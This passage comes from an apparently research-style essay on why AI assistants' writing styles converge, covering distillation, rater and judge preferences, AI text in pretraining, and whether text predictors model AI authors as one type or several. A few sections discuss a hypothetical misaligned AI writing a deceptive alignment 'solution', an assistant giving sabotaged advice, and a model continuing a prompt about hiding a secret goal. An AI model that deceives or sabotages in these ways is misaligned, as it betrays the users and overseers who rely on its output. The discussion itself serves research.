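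| Feature | Change in the distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a list | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Density of lists | −21.1% |
| Embedding | −10.0% |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| How common the words are | +32.5% |
| Lexical diversity | +78.0% |
| Stock opening | +85.1% |
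| Stock closing | +169.0% |

The use of headings showed no significant change. Each model became more consistent in how common its words were, while the models became more different from one another. The distance within a model fell from 0.097 to 0.080, and the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183.

The fall in embedding distance agrees with the trend Patel and colleagues found, although the two groups used different embedding models and mostly different language models. But the sentence-by-sentence measure showed similarity falling. Newer models' answers seem to be more alike in general content but less alike in their particular statements. Differences in length may explain some of the fall in sentence-level similarity, because the extra sentences in a longer answer often have no counterpart in a shorter one.

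The largest increases need some caution because each year has only five models, which make ten pairs, so an increase of 169% could come from one or two developers changing a habit. For example, if all five models always ended with an offer of further help, no pair would differ. If one developer then trained its model to stop, that model would differ from the other four, and the share of differing pairs would rise from 0% to 40%. The significance tests do not rule out this explanation, because they resampled the prompts and not the models. They show that the changes hold across prompts for these five families, but other families may have developed differently.

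The sizes and designs of the models also changed from year to year, and Qiu and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in models that offer it. Their results are good evidence that small open models did not simply converge on one style. We know less about the large commercial models that most people use.

### Why different models can sound alike

On this evidence, the most widely shared features of style are the choice of main points, overall grammar and emotional tone. Models have also become more alike in when they use lists and how often they start a new paragraph. They differ most in whether they open and close with stock phrases, whether they use headings, and how varied their vocabulary is.

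In Qiu and colleagues' ratings, lists had the strongest influence on whether two answers seemed alike in form, while openings, closings and vocabulary mattered little. Small open models were becoming more alike in their use of lists, even as they diverged in several features that readers mostly overlooked. This would explain how AI text can seem more uniform to readers while a classifier can still identify its source. Length is an exception, because readers notice it and models have come to differ more in it.

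ChatGPT's best-known habits in 2023 included using lists and opening with "Certainly!" or a similar phrase. Models now differ more on whether to use such openings than on most other habits, and each model is fairly consistent about it. Lists have become more of a shared convention. This could be because models were trained on ChatGPT's answers or because raters have similar preferences, and none of these distance measurements can distinguish between the two explanations.

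## Which stage of training makes models sound alike

Distillation is the most familiar explanation for why AI models sound alike, but similar tastes among raters or AI-written web pages in pretraining data could have the same effect. The change would happen at a different point in training under each explanation, so researchers can partly test them by comparing the checkpoints that some developers publish after every stage.

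| Cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Fine-tuning on another model's answers passes on its habits | Models become alike during supervised fine-tuning, and models without distilled data lack the style |
| Preferences | Raters and judging models reward the same features everywhere | Models become alike during preference training, even if they never see another model's text |
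| Pretraining | AI-written web pages teach the style to base models | Recent base models already lean towards the style, and older ones do not |

### OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage

Qiu and colleagues applied their 25 measures to two assistants from the Allen Institute, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which builds on Llama 3.1. They compared the two after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and after reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

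On 263 open-ended prompts, the average embedding distance between the two models was 0.252 after fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. DPO accounts for 0.080 of the 0.088 fall. The models' answers also became more similar when compared sentence by sentence, and they shared more word sequences. The average distance between the 18 current models in the same study was 0.176, so the two models became about as similar as an average pair of those models only after preference training.

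Their form changed less uniformly. The models differed more at the end of training than after fine-tuning in whether they used headings, stock openings and stock closings, but less in how densely they used lists. Differences in lexical diversity grew during DPO and then shrank.

These results fit the preference explanation better than copying alone, but they come from a single pair of models. The Allen Institute made both, and OLMo 3's training data builds on Tülu 3's, so models from unrelated companies might behave differently. The comparison also can't show how much fine-tuning contributed. Base models respond reliably only when the prompt includes example answers, so Qiu and colleagues treated them only as a reference.

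A model can also change during preference training for reasons other than preferences. OLMo 3's preference data includes "delta learning" pairs, in which a stronger model writes the preferred answer and a weaker one writes the rejected answer. Training on these pairs is partly a form of copying, because it raises the probability of the stronger model's text.

### Models that repeat themselves more

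Two models can also become more similar without moving towards each other. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let m_A and m_B be the averages of the embeddings of models A's and B's answers to a prompt. Then

D_inter = (D_A + D_B) / 2 + |m_A − m_B|² / 2,

where D_A and D_B are the two intra-model distances. For the 18 current models, the first term is 0.101 and the second must be 0.176 − 0.101 = 0.075. More than half of the distance between models is therefore just the variation within each. If both models start repeating themselves more, the distance between them falls even if their average answers stay as far apart as before.

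Post-training makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of OLMo 3 7B that were trained from the same base model. They had each checkpoint answer every prompt 16 times and measured the embedding distance between its answers, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

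| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on another 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This second round restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Fine-tuning can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it, depending on the training text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to do either.

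RL-Zero was trained without a teacher's answers or preference pairs and kept nearly all of its diversity, so reinforcement learning alone probably didn't cause the narrowing. However, RL-Zero also stayed much closer to its base model in ability. A judging model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of their comparisons with the base model.

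Instruct's 23% loss during DPO is about 0.07 in embedding distance, since the base model's average was 0.32. If Tülu 3 narrowed by a similar amount, that alone would have brought the two models about 0.07 closer. Qiu and colleagues measured a fall of 0.080. The studies used different embedding models and prompts, so one can't simply subtract these figures, but narrowing could explain much of the fall in distance.

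The narrowing mostly affected content. On story prompts, Think's outputs became more similar in content (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (the score for variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80).

### What supervised fine-tuning contributes

Studies that compare base models with later training stages find the largest change at fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers and measured how far each model's choices were from those of 105 models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after fine-tuning, then to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. The share of its answers that matched the other models' most common choice rose from 23% to 54% at fine-tuning.

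Part of that first step is learning to answer at all. But the base model already ranked the other models' favourite answers highly, and fine-tuning mostly made it settle on them. When asked to pick a word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. The word appeared after fine-tuning, although it is rare in OLMo's post-training data, so fine-tuning can evidently bring out a shared habit without many examples of it. The word's share of answers then fell to 7% and 2% in the later stages.

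In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found a similar pattern in short stories. They had the checkpoint from each training stage of OLMo-2 7B and Zephyr 7B write 20 stories for each of ten prompts, then measured how well the other family's base model predicted the stories, using its average loss per token (−log p).

| Change from the base model's stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
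| After supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| After DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | −7.7% | no such stage |

For Zephyr, the average fell from 2.105 to 1.581, so the typical probability of a token rose from 12% to 21%. ChatGPT wrote Zephyr's fine-tuning data, which came from UltraChat. Fine-tuning on text from one company's model made Zephyr's stories much easier for another organisation's base model to predict. Some of the change may only reflect better coherence, since base models sometimes ramble.

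DPO did not make the stories more predictable to the other family's base model, but the stories became increasingly predictable to each family's own finished model. Nik Khah and Bahreini separated the shared style from each family's own by subtracting how predictable the stories were to the other family's finished model. About 68% of the change across stages remained for OLMo-2, and 46% for Zephyr. Post-training therefore gave these models both a shared style and a style specific to each family.

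According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a common LLM story pattern, featuring a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Other habits do not appear in every post-trained model. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin form of the "not X, but Y" construction. Human writers used it 0.942 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times. Twelve open checkpoints ranged from 0 to 1.41, with ten below 0.5. The group included Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, which were trained on GPT-4o's answers and also went through DPO. Neither stage is enough to produce this habit, at least in small models from 2024 and 2025.

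### How shared preferences could produce a shared style

Preference training can turn a slight taste into a strong habit. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y, and let β set how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. In theory, the best solution is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

Suppose raters choose an answer with a list over an otherwise identical one 55% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the list adds log(55/45), or about 0.20, to the reward. With β = 0.1, a common setting, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a list by e², or about 7.4. A model that used lists in 20% of its answers would then use them in 65%. Real training stops short of this optimum, but two companies whose raters share the same taste would still push their models in the same direction without seeing each other's answers.

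In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured such preferences. For each feature, they built 200 pairs by collecting answers that had it and making copies without it. GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models then chose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo's preference for it | Range among the six open models | Open models favouring it |
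|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 37.5–99.25% | 5 of 6 |
| Lists | 75.75% | 50–93.5% | 5 of 6 |
| Links | 87.25% | 27–84.75% | 5 of 6 |
| Emojis | 86.75% | 15–97.25% | 3 of 6 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5–77.75% | 3 of 6 |
| Affirmative tone | 88.75% | 21–85% | 2 of 6 |

The judges mostly agreed about lists but not about an affirmative tone, such as "Certainly!" If developers' judges still differ in this way, preference training would push models towards similar use of lists but different openings. Qiu and colleagues found this pattern both between training stages and between 2024 and 2026, though nobody has shown that the judges' preferences caused it.

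People share some of these preferences. In about 50,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, the winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the losing ones, and contained more lists and bold text. Unlike the matched pairs, these votes don't isolate the effect of format, since a longer answer may also be better.

Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores answers during preference training, on about 71,600 pairs from which they had removed examples of the feature under test. It preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs (0.7%) in which the version with a list always won raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. They then used four reward models to train a Llama 3 assistant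 with DPO. The assistant used more lists and bold text in every case, even with the reward model trained on the filtered data.

### Familiar words and typical answers

The evidence that raters reward particular words is weaker. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. It used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its continuations than in the original abstracts.

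Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because instruction tuning is not known to produce overuse of particular words. But the assistant had been through both kinds of training, and fine-tuning experiments show that models trained on ChatGPT's answers readily copy its vocabulary.

They then tested the preference explanation directly. Participants, mostly from Africa, compared pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one of which had more of the overused words. In 4,039 ratings, they chose that version 52.4% of the time. The main significance test treated every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs. Its standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors from an even split. This is weak evidence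 of any preference. If the preference is real, the formula above would turn it into 2.6 times the odds.

Raters may also favour whatever sounds typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes a 2025 paper by a different Zhang and colleagues, which found that annotators tend to prefer answers that base models consider more probable, even when both answers are equally correct. If the reward includes a term α log p_old(y), the formula gives

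p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + α/β),

leaving out the other parts of the reward. With α equal to β, training squares the probabilities, so a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31. Base models learn from similar corpora and probably have many of the same favourite answers. Strengthening each model's favourites would then make different companies' models more alike.

A feedback loop could make this worse if training also made judging models prefer predictable text more strongly. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of that. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point, though the data could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs of stories that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length.

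### A judge's taste without its text

A GPT model can influence another model's style without writing any of its training answers. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, four models answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. The model in training then learns to favour the answers GPT-4 scored highly, whichever model wrote them. It can learn to use bold text because GPT-4 tends to score it highly, but it has no GPT-written sentences to imitate unless one of the four models is a GPT model. OLMo 3 Instruct's preference data also contains pairs of answers judged by a GPT model.

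This makes it hard to say whether a company has "copied" ChatGPT. A search for distilled answers would not detect the use of a GPT model as a judge. A tool that looks for a teacher's grammar might also miss it if the judge's scores depend more on layout than on sentence structure. If two companies use the same judge, their models could become alike only in the features it rewards and keep different signatures.

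A habit that starts with a reward can later spread through copying. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened at OpenAI. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later investigation found that two thirds of them came from the optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of answers. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

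During training, the model also began to mention goblins more often in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Some of its outputs then went into later fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality. If another company had trained on those answers, its model could have picked up the habit without the reward that started it. Such a reward can also make one model family more distinctive, since other companies had no Nerdy personality to train.

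### AI-written text in pretraining data

Pretraining on AI-written text is the hardest explanation to test, because few developers publish their corpora. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that one can't rule out other models' outputs in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such outputs.

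The total share of AI text in a corpus is a poor guide to its effect. A base model adapts to the text in front of it, so what counts is the share among similar texts. Suppose AI wrote 2% of a corpus, and a certain kind of helpful opening occurs in 30% of AI texts but only 0.1% of human ones. Among texts with that opening, AI wrote

0.02 × 0.30 / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 86%.

If a prompt and opening looked like a conversation with an assistant, the model would continue mostly in the style of AI text, even though people wrote nearly all of its training text.

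The names that base models give themselves show that they learn from such text, but a base model can learn what an assistant sounds like without writing that way by default. *Who Put the I in AI?* tested a 1-billion-parameter OLMo base model at 24 checkpoints over four trillion tokens of pretraining. The model's tendency to describe itself as an AI stayed flat, although the corpus contained the kind of text that should have taught it to do so. This was a test of self-description in a small model, so it is weak evidence about the use of lists or vocabulary.

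A model can also learn much of the style without pretraining on AI text. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Yet Lin and colleagues found that when its base version was given part of an assistant's reply, the word it rated most likely to come next was usually the one the assistant had used. It had presumably learned to write organised explanations from text written by people.

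### Assistants without another model's answers

If copying were the only cause, an assistant that had never trained on another model's text would not share the style. The closest example is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They took its first example answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books to avoid teaching it modern ideas of how a chatbot should sound.

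Levine and colleagues then used preference training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging talkie's answers. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the 7-billion-parameter version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles". It had picked up this well-known habit of modern assistants from Claude's judgements, without having Claude's answers to copy.

They give no count of the lists, and the model could already write lists because it was trained on cookbooks. The corpus also included some later text, since this version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, but that isn't evidence that it included text from ChatGPT. The 13-billion-parameter version is a less useful test because its training ended with fine-tuning on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

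ByteDance's Doubao may be a commercial example of an assistant trained without distillation, if the company's reported ban on the practice held. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Doubao was about as similar to GPT-4o as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, and less similar than Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V3. We would expect this if assistants share a basic style even without copying, and distillation makes them more alike. But the comparison included no human answers, so it doesn't show how an unrelated writer would score.

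Levine and colleagues already have most of what a better experiment would need. They built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture but trained on recent web text, and compared the two models on language, arithmetic and general knowledge. Giving both models the same post-training, in one version with a judge's preferences and in another with a teacher's answers, would show how much of the style each method adds and whether modern web text makes a difference.

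## Whether a text predictor would learn AI writing as one author

Post-training determines how an assistant writes. A model learns to predict that writing during pretraining, along with text by all kinds of other authors, usually without labels that name the author. It may come to treat all AI assistants as one type of author, or it may distinguish between GPT, Claude and the others.

### Why the grouping matters

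*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how people could safely use a model that only predicts text, for example by having it predict what very good human researchers would write. The model's predictions depend on what kind of author is likely to have produced the text so far. The paper's example is an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional people but by 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if someone asks for work beyond human ability, such as a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe, the model may treat an AI as the likely author and predict what that AI would write. That AI could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and its "solution" could be written to deceive. The risk grows as AI text makes up more of the training corpus, because any given document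 is then more likely to have an AI author.

The paper also includes an early example of a model inferring an AI author. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote a short article under the heading "The future of AI". When the words "This article was written by" followed the article, the model completed them with "an AI writer". When the same words came directly after the heading, it completed them with "Sophia". The article's style may therefore have changed the prediction, although the position of the words may also have mattered. The model had been trained to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to mention AI.

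How a text predictor groups authors affects what it predicts they will write. Suppose five assistants are equally common in a corpus, and one gives sabotaged advice in 10% of its answers while the other four never do. A predictor that treats all AIs as one type of author would predict sabotage in 2% of answers from any assistant. Once it had identified the writer, a predictor with a separate type for each assistant would predict sabotage in 10% of answers from the sabotaging assistant and none from the others. The single-type predictor would apply what it learned about any AI to every text that sounds AI-written.

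### What a predictor gains by telling authors apart

We can write a prediction as a weighted sum over possible authors a:

P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ P(a | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | a, x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

The first factor is the probability that a is the author, given the text so far. The second is the probability that this author would write the token xₜ next.

A predictor with one averaged AI style never updates the first factor. It always uses the same weights wₐ, which are the authors' shares of AI text. Let Q be the resulting average distribution and Pₐ the true author's distribution for the next token. The predictor's expected loss on that token is then higher than necessary by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

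D(Pₐ‖Q) = Σ Pₐ(v) log(Pₐ(v) / Q(v)),

with the sum running over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The predictor pays this cost again on every token, so the total grows with length. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a text of 500 tokens costs an extra 10 nats, which corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in the probability of the whole text.

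A predictor that updates its weights as it reads does much better. The probability it gives to a whole text x is

P(x) = Σ wₐPₐ(x) ≥ wₐPₐ(x),

because none of the terms in the sum can be negative. Taking logarithms gives

−log P(x) ≤ −log Pₐ(x) + log(1/wₐ).

Its total loss is therefore at most log(1/wₐ) nats higher than that of a predictor that knew the author from the start, however long the text is. With five equally likely authors, the limit is log 5, or about 1.6 nats. The table shows how soon predicting the averaged style leads to a higher total loss if it adds 0.02 nats per token.

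| Author's share of AI text | Most that updating can cost | Length at which the averaged style has cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1.6 nats | 80 tokens |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 230 tokens |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats | 460 tokens |

The 0.02 is an assumption, but the accuracy of classifiers gives some idea of the real value. If a classifier picks the right one of K equally common authors with error rate e, a result called Fano's inequality says that the text carries at least

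log K − h(e) − e log(K − 1)

nats of information about its author, where h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e). A predictor that never updates must lose at least this much on average. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 97.1% of the time with five chat systems, which gives a minimum of 1.44 nats for a whole answer. That is far less than 10, so high accuracy on whole answers doesn't show that the averaged style is expensive. Their result for the first token is more informative. An accuracy of about 50% from that token alone implies a loss of at least 0.22 nats there, eleven times the assumed average. Most later tokens depend more on grammar and subject, so they should cost less.

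The saving also has to be large enough to affect what the model learns. If one assistant wrote 0.1% of a corpus, recognising it would save about 8.4 nats per 500-token answer in the example, but only about 0.00002 nats per token of the corpus, and a small model would gain more by learning other things. A model is therefore more likely to learn separate subtypes for assistants that are common in the corpus, and larger models should learn more of them. This fits Zhong's finding that base models linked a style to the name of GPT or Claude much more readily than to the rarer DeepSeek.

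There is some direct evidence that models update their estimate of who is speaking as they read. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question in the role of a pirate captain, a drill sergeant or a noir detective. The same model then read each answer under a prompt that described only a helpful assistant. In the first 20 tokens, its average surprise (−log p) was two to three times as high as under the matching role prompt, but the gap had narrowed considerably by token 80. This narrowing is what one would expect if the model was inferring the speaker from the text. However, the roles were much more distinct than two AI assistants are, and the model had already been post-trained.

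*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies a similar argument to people. It defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Someone with the same persona throughout may write formally at work and casually to friends, so a predictor has to model both the speaker and the situation. Register depends on the situation, so two assistants can share one and still be separate author types.

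### Asking models who wrote a text

The most direct test is to ask language models which model wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. Each model wrote stories, technical explanations and opinion essays, 100 of them about 100 words long and another 100 about 500 words long. Every model then had to pick the writer of each text from a list of all ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them.

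The guesses were almost unrelated to which model had written the text. The preference for two families doesn't explain the low score by itself, because a model that named only GPT or Claude models could still have scored 40% by correctly identifying all of their texts.

In the reasoning behind their answers, the models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the top models and credited them with good writing. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained a "not merely X but Y" construction. Gemini had actually written the text, and it used "not merely" more than any other model in the test. GPT-5 also rejected its own name as fake because it believed OpenAI had not released such a model yet.

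The models did no better when Bai and colleagues asked only whether they had written a text themselves. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models' accuracy averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. GLM-4.5, which called itself Claude in half of its interviews, answered "yes" for nearly half of the texts.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar reliance on quality in ten older models. Each model wrote questions meant to help it recognise its own answers later, then tried to pick out its answer from two, three or five. With two answers to choose from, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The models mostly chose the answer they judged best. Accuracy exceeded 90% on a few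 questions, often because the model's answers had an unusual opening, refusal or layout.

Other researchers had reported that models could recognise their own text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how each study set the task. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, found in 2024 that GPT-4 could reliably distinguish its own text from human writing. But a model with only one broad AI type could pass that test by labelling anything that sounds like AI as its own. It would fail Bai and colleagues' test, in which all the candidates were AI models. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that models have separate types for different assistants.

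St. Amand and colleagues tested whether 21 models from seven providers could tell their own writing from another model's. The models did better when comparing two texts than when judging one alone. In these comparisons, their judgements of authorship closely followed their judgements of quality, and the two shared 61% to 89% of their variation, depending on the kind of text. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how each model would do against a rival with the same rating on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena. In comparisons of two texts, the estimate was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly so for 17, so most of the models had at least some ability to recognise their own writing.

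In Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.2 usually recognised Kimi K2.6's texts as Moonshot's, so the failure in 2025 did not reflect a permanent limit of language models.

### Why a guess can understate what a model uses

To name a text's author, a model has to recognise the style, connect it to a name and set aside its assumptions about which companies make good models. To predict the text, it only has to change the probabilities of the next tokens. A model whose training data ends before Kimi K2's release has no name for Kimi's style, but it can still get better at predicting Kimi's habits after reading a paragraph of its writing.

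G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models distinguish their own text from other models' text without being asked. They measured the entropy of each next-token prediction,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on anyone else's. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those with about 2 billion.

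G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether someone else had written the beginning of its reply. They could reverse its answer by replacing its stored internal record of the user's question. Replacing only the part of this record's effect that was related to entropy and surprise left the answer unchanged, while replacing only the rest reversed it. The model's answer therefore depended on a different mechanism from the one that lowered its entropy, so a wrong answer to such a question is weak evidence about what shapes the model's predictions.

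A little training can improve this ability. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to recognise their own text, using about 100 examples from each dataset. The models generally also improved on formats and kinds of text they hadn't been trained on. With so few examples, they were probably learning to use distinctions they could already make. They could also learn to claim another model's text as their own.

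Researchers can also look for authorship inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, used one to separate short news summaries by Llama 3.1 8B from summaries by people. Given a random summary of each kind, without the article, the probe ranked them correctly 99.2% of the time. Ranking them by the probability Llama gave to each text was correct only 47.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The activations held information that the text's overall probability did not show. But all the human summaries came from the BBC, so the probe may partly have learned the BBC's house style. The test also didn't compare one AI with another.

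*Represented but misread* (2026) used linear probes to look for authorship information in the base and final versions of six model families. It reports that models can represent this information but misread it, and that post-training changes how they read it out.

### What base models have learned about AI authors

Most of these tests use post-trained models, which have had extra training on one assistant's text. G. and Lindsey also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. It had nearly the same entropy on answers from its own assistant version as on answers from the other four models. For OLMo-3 32B, a difference in entropy between its own assistant's answers and other models' answers first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Preference training extended the difference to other positions, and reinforcement learning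 made it larger.

Entropy measures how confident a prediction is, not which tokens it favours, so similar entropy across assistants doesn't show that a base model treats them all as one author. The model might give 80% to "Certainly" at the start of a ChatGPT answer and 80% to "Here" at the start of a Claude answer, and its entropy could be the same in both cases.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) counts both real and fictional AI systems among the characters that a model learns to simulate in pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper also describes a stricter version, in which a base model keeps a distribution over hypotheses about the context of a text, such as what sort of author wrote it. Fine-tuning on an answer raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. These weights are the first factor in the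 weighted sum above, with training examples as the evidence.

Some of their evidence suggests that models apply what they learn about one AI to others. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They consider it very unlikely that Claude's training rewarded such a goal, so the model must have drawn on a general idea of what AIs are like. They report that internal features related to chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active while a model plays the Assistant. Text about earlier chatbots may gradually build a concept of an AI assistant that later models reuse.

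Base models also represent a speaker's traits from very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions for four traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and these could still steer the finished assistant. However, many authors can share a trait, so representing one is not the same as identifying a particular author.

Marks and colleagues warn against treating a post-trained assistant as a pure predictor. In one test, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and one it dislikes if tails. When the researchers had Claude continue the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed the model's predictions even outside the Assistant's replies, so an assistant's predictions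 about AI authors may also differ from its base model's.

### One type, several types or types within a type

A text predictor could plausibly learn AI writing as a single type of author, because assistants have so much in common compared with other writers. In G.'s study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled its own one-sentence summaries as its own with a probability of 85–88%. It did the same about as often for summaries by a base model, but almost never for human ones. When G. gave the model various roles and asked which texts it had written in each, the roles fell into two groups. One contained the default assistant, the librarian, the professor and the robot, and the other contained the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare. In a role from the first group, the model mostly labelled texts from that group as its own and those from the second as someone else's. It thus seems to classify assistant-like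 writing as one broad category. A predictor could also apply a single type to new assistants that have no text in the corpus yet.

If a text predictor learned AI writing as one type of author, that type might depend more on register than on whether a machine wrote the text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. The detectors often judged text by base models to be overwhelmingly human, but not text by the assistants made from those models. A predictor could make the same distinction, and it would then not group an AI that wrote like an ordinary person with the assistants.

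The loss calculation and the way base models respond to fine-tuning both suggest that a text predictor would learn several types of AI author. In Zhong's experiments, base models trained on Claude's answers began to call themselves Claude even though the answers never mentioned the name. They would have been unlikely to do this if pretraining had merged Claude and GPT into one author. Openings and vocabulary have also diverged since 2024, at least among small open models, so distinguishing between their developers should now improve a predictor's accuracy more.

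A nested structure can account for both sets of evidence. In it, the probability of a particular author splits into steps:

P(Claude | x) = P(AI assistant | x) · P(Claude | AI assistant, x).

If AI assistants wrote 2% of a corpus and Claude wrote a fifth of that, having to infer that Claude wrote a text would add at most log 50 + log 5, or 3.9 + 1.6 = 5.5 nats, to the predictor's total loss on that text. The limit would be the same if Claude had a separate, unconnected type, so it doesn't favour nesting Claude within a general assistant type. Nesting helps when data is scarce. After one paragraph by a new assistant, the predictor can use what it has learned about assistants in general, then add details as more text appears. With a single type for all assistants, it would miss those details, and with unconnected types, it would have to learn each assistant from scratch.

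Text contains enough information to make finer distinctions between models. Modarres and colleagues could detect differences between distilled models and their teachers, and between versions of one base model with different small adaptations. Text predictors probably learn these finer distinctions less well than broad ones. Zhong's student models, for example, identified the teacher's family correctly more often than its version.

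On this evidence, nesting is the most likely structure for large base models with recent training data. But the evidence for the upper level comes mostly from post-trained models, and the evidence for separate families comes mainly from what base models call themselves after fine-tuning. Neither shows how much of what a base model learns about one assistant carries over to another.

### An experiment that could decide

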